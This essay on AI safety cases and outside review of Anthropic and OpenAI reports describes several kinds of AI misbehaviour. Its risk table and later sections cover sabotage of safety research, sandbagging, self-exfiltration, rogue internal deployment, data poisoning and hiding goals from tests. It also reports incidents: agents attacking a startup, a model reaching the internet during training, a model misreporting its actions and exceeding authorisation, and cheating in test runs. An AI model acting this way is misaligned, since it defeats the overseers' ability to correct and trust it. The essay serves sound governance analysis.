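| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Complex actions, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | Complex actions, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately complex actions, moderately often | Strong | Moderate |
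| Escaping from the company's computers and operating alone | Complex actions, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running itself inside the company without permission for a long time | Complex actions, moderately often | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other large AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions inside major governments | Moderately complex actions, very often | Strong | Weak |

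The risk of deliberately poor safety research shows how the ratings work. A model could write buggy code, propose unpromising experiments or report false data slightly more often than expected for its ability. Each act would be easy, and monitors might miss it because a model can do a simple task badly without writing down a plan. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 has no inclination to do this. It adds that people still take part in every critical stage of its research, so deliberate underperformance would probably not make a given experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long.

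The weakest ratings are for the risk that a model keeps running inside the company without permission. Anthropic rates the model's lack of inclination to do this as only moderately reassuring and monitoring as weakly reassuring, and it lists no other substantial protection. Its confidence therefore depends heavily on how difficult the task is. A more capable successor would find the task easier, so this part of the argument could fail sooner than others.

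Anthropic concludes that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". It also lists weaknesses in its safeguards. Its automatic monitors do not cover every internal use and cover no external use, it has not tested them from end to end, and it made only a modest effort to check whether staff reliably report bad behaviour. A reader can follow the argument from the conclusion to the evidence and see where Anthropic is least sure, which is most of what the definition of a safety case requires.

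### Companies that describe a process

OpenAI has written more about how to make safety cases than about why any particular model is safe. In September 2026, two months after a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a startup, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes, the guidelines apply only to this kind of training and do not cover the decision to deploy a model, internally or externally.

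OpenAI's guidelines are fairly specific about procedure. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's summary for a Chinese financial news site, explains that the safety case must address training, containment and monitoring. Another member of staff then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants to make senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and reflect this in their performance reviews.

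A compulsory dissent is a useful addition because someone whose job is to find faults may look where the main author would not. Anthropic's report includes some unfavourable evidence, but Anthropic chose it. The reply to the dissent also gives later reviewers a record of the disagreement, though this would help the public only if OpenAI published it. The guidelines provide for public disclosure after an investigation into a serious misalignment incident, which is much narrower than a promise to publish the safety case for every run.

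In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account to deployment. Models pass from research to internal use and then to the public, and each move requires a safety review. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's goals, it relies on isolation and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Once staff and customers use the model for real work, isolation becomes impractical, so the model's good behaviour matters more. OpenAI gives some reasons for this arrangement and lists safety cases among its new processes, but readers cannot learn from a description of the checks why a particular model passed them.

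Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, praised the September guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that following all of them would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of Mowshowitz's worries was that the guidelines rely on listing dangers, because a developer can deal with every danger on a list and still miss one that nobody thought of. Anthropic's eight pathways have the same limitation. Anthropic argues that they are representative because nearly all the risk would have to pass through one of them or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. This claim covers dangers nobody has yet identified, so it is among the hardest parts of the case to test.

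Google DeepMind publishes a Frontier Safety Framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a separate report on how the model performed against them. Such reports cover whether a model crossed a threshold, but most of the argument for the threshold itself is in the framework. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company, goes further. It uses tests of a model's ability to evade oversight to build part of an inability argument, on the reasoning that a model that fails them almost certainly could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. Other companies have published less. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and added one the following month.

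### How low is "very low"?

A safety case has to define "safe enough", but Anthropic describes the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" and gives no number. That phrase could describe a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and people who would accept the second might reject the first.

Anthropic has a good reason not to publish a numerical estimate of the risk. Nobody has enough records of models sabotaging their developers to estimate how often it happens, so a precise figure would overstate what the company knows. But Anthropic could still have stated how much risk would be too much, which would have let readers dispute the limit. For example, it could have said that it would withhold a model if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 10,000, while admitting that it could only judge this roughly.

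Anthropic believes its conclusion holds both for the marginal risk, which is what its models add to the danger from other developers' systems, and for the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering the absolute risk is useful because a developer that considered only the marginal risk could excuse almost anything by pointing to less careful competitors. But this does not explain why anyone outside Anthropic should accept the absolute risk.

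OpenAI's stated standard is no more precise. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, says the company does not deploy a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The word "sufficiently" leaves the decision to whoever applies the rule. xAI did give numbers in its August 2025 framework, including a limit of less than 50% on how often a model may lie in a standard honesty test. Anyone can check a model against that limit, but a reader cannot work out from it how much risk the model poses to the public or how likely a disaster is.

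In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to say at what level of capability they would pause development.

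The scoring also covered how companies set their risk tolerance, including whether they consult the public or seek guidance from regulators. The assessors found almost nothing to credit on this point at any of the twelve companies. Low marks for a framework do not prove that a company's models are dangerous, because the quality of a written policy may not reflect how careful the company is. The marks for consultation are better evidence about legitimacy, because a company that had consulted the public would have every reason to publicize it.

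### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Anthropic promised in the Opus 4.6 system card to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch, so readers could check its reasoning only when it was too late for objections to affect the release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, completed its review in March, about five weeks after the model came out.

Anthropic says that it deployed Opus 4.6 internally even earlier, before the public release, and that a substantial part of the sabotage risk comes from internal use. By the company's own account, internal deployment may have been the most important decision, yet it went longest without a published argument. During that time, Anthropic's staff were already using the model in safety research.

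A late report can still be useful. If someone had found a serious error, Anthropic could have restricted or withdrawn Opus 4.6, which would have been a remedy for slow forms of sabotage, such as biased research, but not for a sudden disaster. Waiting also gives reviewers evidence they can't have in advance, such as several weeks of public use without a major incident. A developer could get some of that evidence and still publish before general release by first offering the model to a small group under close supervision.

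Anthropic has since begun publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, including one in August 2026. Regular publication makes it harder for a company to stay silent when the news is bad. It also means reports are timed by the calendar rather than by deployment decisions, so a model may be released months after one report and weeks before the next.

OpenAI's September guidelines require a team to complete its safety case before it can start or continue a training run. In September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. These decisions are better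 evidence that internal checks can change an outcome than any description of the checks. But the public learned about the decisions afterwards and had no part in setting the standard that the model had failed.

Commercial pressure also affects the quality of the arguments staff write just before a launch. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving in 2026. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he complained that the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's account, but few people were better placed to know how the company produced these reports.

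### When a company changes its own standard

A published standard constrains a developer only if the developer cannot easily replace it. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In late February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, it published a third version of the policy. Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and several of its strictest safeguards appear only among the recommendations.

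One reason the company gave was that tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too crude to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet the most demanding security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and outside review of some of those reports.

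Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told *Time* that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that if there were no firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are catching up and the safeguards are not ready, and those were roughly the conditions that Anthropic gave as reasons to drop it.

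Anthropic's reasoning may still be correct. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, the world could become more dangerous, and honest reports may do more good than a promise that nobody believes. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, so anyone could criticise it. But the people exposed to the risk had no say in whether the reasons were good enough. Anthropic released itself from its own promise, so readers of any later safety case cannot be sure how long its standard will last.

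OpenAI has similar freedom. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company said that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also updates its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, though it has to follow changes in the law when it does. Google DeepMind's internal councils approve its responses when a model reaches an alert threshold. A company that can revise its own rules can improve them quickly after an accident, as OpenAI set out to do, but it can also loosen them just as quickly.

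Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that competition puts a developer at a disadvantage if it is careful alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, which would rise only as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. This is an unusual admission for companies that also ask the public to rely on standards they set for themselves. If competition pushes every developer towards accepting more risk, a company that can change its own standard will tend to weaken it.

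### Objections from safety engineers

Even a stable standard is useful only if the argument that it has been met is sound. Feakins and colleagues criticized over-reliance on tests at release mainly in researchers' templates and sketches, but their criticism also bears on the case for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem, because its first claim is about how it trains models and it usually explains why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. But to support the claim about training, it mostly reports that similar methods have not produced dangerous goals before. An aircraft designer can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then test a wing to check the calculation, but Anthropic cannot calculate which goals a training run will produce. It has to infer them from behaviour, and it expects to repeat much of that work when the next model differs too much from the last.

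Defenders of AI safety cases mostly concede this point but argue that making them is still worthwhile. OpenAI accepts that its safety cases may not become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Buhl and colleagues, writing before the York critique, started from the more basic demand that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That demand applies however mature the method is. Critics can also use an imperfect argument to see where to look for weaknesses. The admirer of Anthropic's pilot report found its conclusion unsurprising and thought the report was important mainly as a precedent.

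This is a good defence of writing and publishing safety cases, but a much weaker one of relying on them. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, a well-written but incomplete case is a reason for caution. OpenAI's decision to require safety cases for training does bring the method closer to its origins, because a team that has to justify a run before it starts can still change the design.

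### Redactions and the case for secrecy

Developers also have good reasons not to publish everything. An explanation of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build one. A full account of how a company monitors its models could show an attacker, or a later model trained on the document, how to avoid detection. Companies also want to keep valuable methods from competitors.

In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It showed the full version to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

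METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* is the fullest published check on how Anthropic applied that rule. METR used four tests, which it had already used on the pilot report:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
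- **Materiality:** does any removed passage bear on a point where the reviewer substantially disagrees with the company?

Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but it found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and it thought the public-safety redaction also protected operational security. It thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm to itself. The redacted material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

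Secrecy of this kind may not be legitimate even if each cut was sensible. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accepted that government officials sometimes have to keep secrets, but held that they must defend the policy of secrecy in public. For example, unmarked police cars would be useless if the police published their number plates. Citizens can still debate, without knowing the plates, whether the police should have such cars and what they may use them for.

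Anthropic passes the easier part of this test. It published its rule before readers had to ask, showed where it had applied the rule, and let an outsider compare the two versions. The rule on misuse is also easy to defend to the people at risk, because they have a strong interest in keeping dangerous details from potential attackers.

The commercial rule is harder to justify to the people exposed to a catastrophe, who might even want competitors to copy a method that makes models safer. Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides how much public benefit would outweigh its own interest. Legislatures can change a secrecy policy that officials defend, and voters can remove those officials. Anthropic published and explained its rule, but it did not need anyone's agreement, and nobody outside the company has the power to revise it. METR could say that some information should be released,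 but Anthropic remained free to withhold it.

Gutmann and Thompson also distinguish between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is keeping something from them, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to know. A marked redaction in the Opus 4.6 report is a shallow secret because readers can see that a passage is missing and ask why. They have no such sign of information that Anthropic never included.

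The report left out a good deal of information. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's view of how serious a problem was. It learned that the automated scoring of training tasks had failed on 4% of them, which the report described only as a small minority, and that staff had then done a basic manual check of those tasks. It also learned of methodological problems in the experiments on hidden side tasks. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts. The four tests therefore apply to what a company deletes from its argument but not to what it never included, which can matter more.

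Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, has negotiated terms with OpenAI that address part of this problem. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish something it learned only from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. That would turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because readers would know that the secret exists but not what it is.

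### Documents that few people can read

A company can also publish information in a form that hardly anyone will use. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and would take more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. The report on Opus 4.6 is about 50 pages, but readers must also consult the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy and several research papers to check its evidence.

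The report is long partly because a serious argument needs detail. A shorter report would have left out the limits of the monitors or the awkward result about hidden side tasks, and specialists need such details to find mistakes. But the longer a report is, the more everyone else has to depend on experts to interpret it, which is Pamuk's worry about disclosure.

Anthropic puts a one-page overview near the front of the Opus 4.6 report. It defines sabotage, describes how the company uses the model, lists the main safeguards and gives the overall assessment of "very low but not negligible". A reader without technical training could understand most of it in a few minutes. The page could also have included a system-level justification of the kind Pamuk recommends, starting with how large a chance of catastrophe Anthropic was willing to accept.

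## What independent reviewers found and on what terms

Few people will read a long safety argument closely enough to find its mistakes, so most have to rely on independent reviewers from outside the company. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, the nonprofit that checked Anthropic's redactions, published at least five reviews of Anthropic's arguments. METR accepted each time that the risk was low, but it had serious doubts about some of the reasoning. Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish.

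### Checking the pilot report

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its pilot sabotage report in August 2025. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both weaker than Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted text, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and some of the test data. They listed the assumptions their judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. They wanted Anthropic's employees to be able to read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

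METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them privately. By the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's.

One of METR's questions exposed a mistake by Anthropic. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Training that puts pressure on this reasoning can teach a model to keep it looking innocent. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published text could hardly have discovered this. But METR depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly and could not verify some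 of the figures it received. It acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

METR graded its objections as minor if they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if they cast real doubt on one of the claims without affecting the conclusion, and critical if they would probably have changed the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. The drop is only a rough measure of how much Anthropic improved its report, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had also fixed problems that METR raised in conversation.

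METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without stating them in the reasoning that people read. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage, though the second reason gets weaker as new models become more capable.

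### Evidence that Anthropic did not have at release

METR began its review of the Opus 4.6 report in February 2026, after the model's release, and finished in March. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and three of its four general claims. It marked itself "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on that claim.

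METR gave two main reasons for its doubts. Models can often recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. In its own tests, for example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in 5, although it had checked the two models differently.

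METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers in the system card, while the sabotage report gave only the unanimous result.

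METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. A reviewer is right to use such evidence, but a safety case is supposed to justify a release before it happens, and Anthropic had to decide without that evidence. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show how confident it would have been on the day of the release, though it might still have agreed.

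A few weeks without incident are also better evidence about some dangers than others. If a model can do things nobody expected, some of its many users will probably find out and say so. But there is very little evidence from those weeks about a disaster that might happen once in thousands of years, or about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

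In May 2026, METR reviewed a different argument about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found this conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it fully automated it.

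METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic then planned some revisions. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of those changes and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

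A model can be safe even though its safety case is bad. METR's review was reassuring about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but not about whether Anthropic had shown good grounds for its confidence in February. Lazar thinks people have a claim to protection from decisions that are right only by luck. Anthropic may have had better evidence than it published, so it would be unfair to call it merely lucky, but the public had no way of knowing that.

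METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one on the report as it first received it and one on Anthropic's revised text, and it recommends the first. Anthropic's revisions improved the sabotage report, allowing METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. But a reader who saw only the second review would think the original argument was better than it was, and the original was closer in time to the decision to release the model.

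### More access, less published evidence

METR has also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review relatively lightweight because they had seen only the company's internal version of the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list a section in which Claude reviewed the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

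For the second part, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning should come before the danger is high. A company that recognises such a threshold late loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

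METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR used interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data, and its own staff disagreed about some of the results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing.

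Readers could not check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In March, the redactions had made little difference to METR's conclusions. METR learned far more in the autumn than in the spring, but it could show readers a smaller share of the evidence it relied on.

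Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement. Some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who give the public their reasoned conclusions. This is sensible if the evaluators know how to judge the evidence and the public has reason to trust them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but someone reviewing a safety case also has to decide what counts as good evidence,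 and other researchers can criticise that decision only if they can see the evidence too. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot examine. Anthropic's approach may be the best available for information that really is dangerous, but Cotra's objection is strong where the company is mainly protecting a commercial advantage.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who can block the review

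METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, although Scripps News notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which also helps with its other research. Its financial tie to these companies is weaker than an auditor's tie to clients who pay its fees. But METR cannot easily replace the access. If the leading developers stopped inviting it in, it could still test public models but could no longer review what happens inside the companies. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

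In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

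None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR wrote that it offered this option partly because it depends on good working relationships with developers. For the same reason, it challenged few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

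A careful writer might have dropped those claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. It is more worrying that a company could withdraw silently if it expected a bad result, leaving readers to see only the companies that were content to stay. Anthropic had a more drastic power during the March review, since it could have vetoed publication altogether. But it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. A veto that visible would do a company some harm, which it could avoid by withdrawing silently.

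OpenAI set stricter terms for a pilot that summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring for three weeks. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

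| Review | What the reviewers could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written and spoken answers, one staff interview | Anthropic checked the text under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and written answers | Anthropic could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor point |
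| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and confidential information | Companies could redact or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
| OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some staff | Public summary only; reviewers could not disclose redactions independently |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
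| Research section of Anthropic's report, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |

The companies published few signs of heavy interference before November 2026. The table records a check or a veto by Anthropic in three of METR's reviews, and for those METR reported at most small changes of wording and no change to its conclusions. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much a reviewer holds back in advance when the company has final approval. METR wanted to replace the general veto with a right to redact, and by November it had achieved that for its work on automated research.

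### Reviewers inside the companies

In October 2026, after signing a White House accord that called for outside audits, Anthropic took in six METR employees as embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. Reuters reports that they have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

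Anthropic does not give all its evaluators these rights. It is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons under those terms, though Anthropic has said it may expand them later. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish still isn't fully independent.

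OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed something.

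Anthropic gives the broadest access to a single organisation, whose staff can follow up problems that nobody had thought to ask about. OpenAI uses four organisations, which may notice different things, so its assessment depends less on one group's judgement. But if each keeps to its own scope, a problem outside all four scopes could go unexamined. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could also matter a great deal close to a launch, because a finding that appears a month late cannot help anyone object to the release.

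Both companies negotiated these terms. Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR had publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Public pressure may have helped METR get better terms, but a less well-known reviewer would have much less bargaining power.

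Some former OpenAI staff think such agreements don't address the underlying problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned about a month before OpenAI announced the four partnerships. In his resignation essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson agreed with others who had recently left that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and argued that culture matters more than specific rules or laws. According to Digital Market Reports in October 2026, OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Its 11-day halt to training in September supports the second claim.

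Robinson's criticism also applies to outside assessors, although it was not written about them. Reviewers mostly work with evidence that a company's employees have chosen to collect. If those employees are rushing to launch, they may never run the test that would have revealed a problem. Embedded evaluators are more likely to notice this than someone who receives a finished report, because they can watch how staff respond to warnings. The public benefits only if the evaluators are also allowed to report on the company's practices. Anthropic's terms with METR explicitly cover Anthropic's practices, and OpenAI's agreements will be less useful here if they cover only technical matters.

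### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

The value of a favourable review depends on how often the reviewer would have objected to a bad argument. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that developers write 1,000 safety cases and 900 of them are sound. The reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones and so agrees with 810. It catches 70% of the 100 unsound cases and mistakenly agrees with the other 30. The share of approved cases that are sound is then

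810 / (810 + 30) ≈ 0.96.

The reviewer's agreement has raised a reader's confidence in the case from 90% to about 96%. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the unsound cases, it agrees with 80 of them, and the result is

810 / (810 + 80) ≈ 0.91.

The reader has learned hardly anything from that review. If a reviewer objected to sound and unsound cases equally often, the reader's confidence would stay at exactly 90%, however long the report was.

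An objection can be much more informative. The better of these two reviewers objects to 160 cases, 90 of them sound, so an objection should lower a reader's confidence that a case is sound from 90% to about 56%. A company that can block unfavourable reviews can therefore suppress the findings that would change people's minds most.

A developer could also hide every objection and take the case to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes, at least one of the two would approve 891 of the sound cases and 51 of the unsound ones. A reader who saw only the approvals should then be about 95% confident that an approved case is sound, rather than 96%. The loss is small with two reviewers but grows with each further attempt. Nothing in METR's accounts suggests that a developer has done this, but if the terms allow silent withdrawal, the public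 would have no way to find out.

Nobody knows how often METR catches unsound safety cases. It found the mistake about training pressure and the miscounted survey answer, so it does more than approve what it receives, but the errors it found don't show how many it missed. Researchers could estimate this rate by giving reviewers safety cases with planted flaws. Some flaws would need to be in the evidence as well as in the reasoning, because a reviewer who relies on the same misleading tests as the developer will probably make the same mistake.

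The calculation is about whether an argument is sound, which is a separate question from whether a model is safe. In its May review, METR objected to Anthropic's argument but agreed with its conclusion. A news report that METR found the risk very low would have been accurate, but would have left out its objection to the safety case.

### Why a favourable review does not authorise a release

No review arrangement that METR, Anthropic or OpenAI has described lets an outside reviewer stop a release. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy gives a say over major advances in capability to its chief science officer, its chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company commits only to work towards a practice of seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews of its risk reports. At OpenAI, the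 power to veto a training run also belongs to senior company leaders.

Reviewers can still influence a decision by persuading those leaders or by warning everyone else. Anthropic corrected its reports several times after METR's questions, which suggests that it takes the criticism seriously. But in each of these reviews METR has agreed that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR publicly concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

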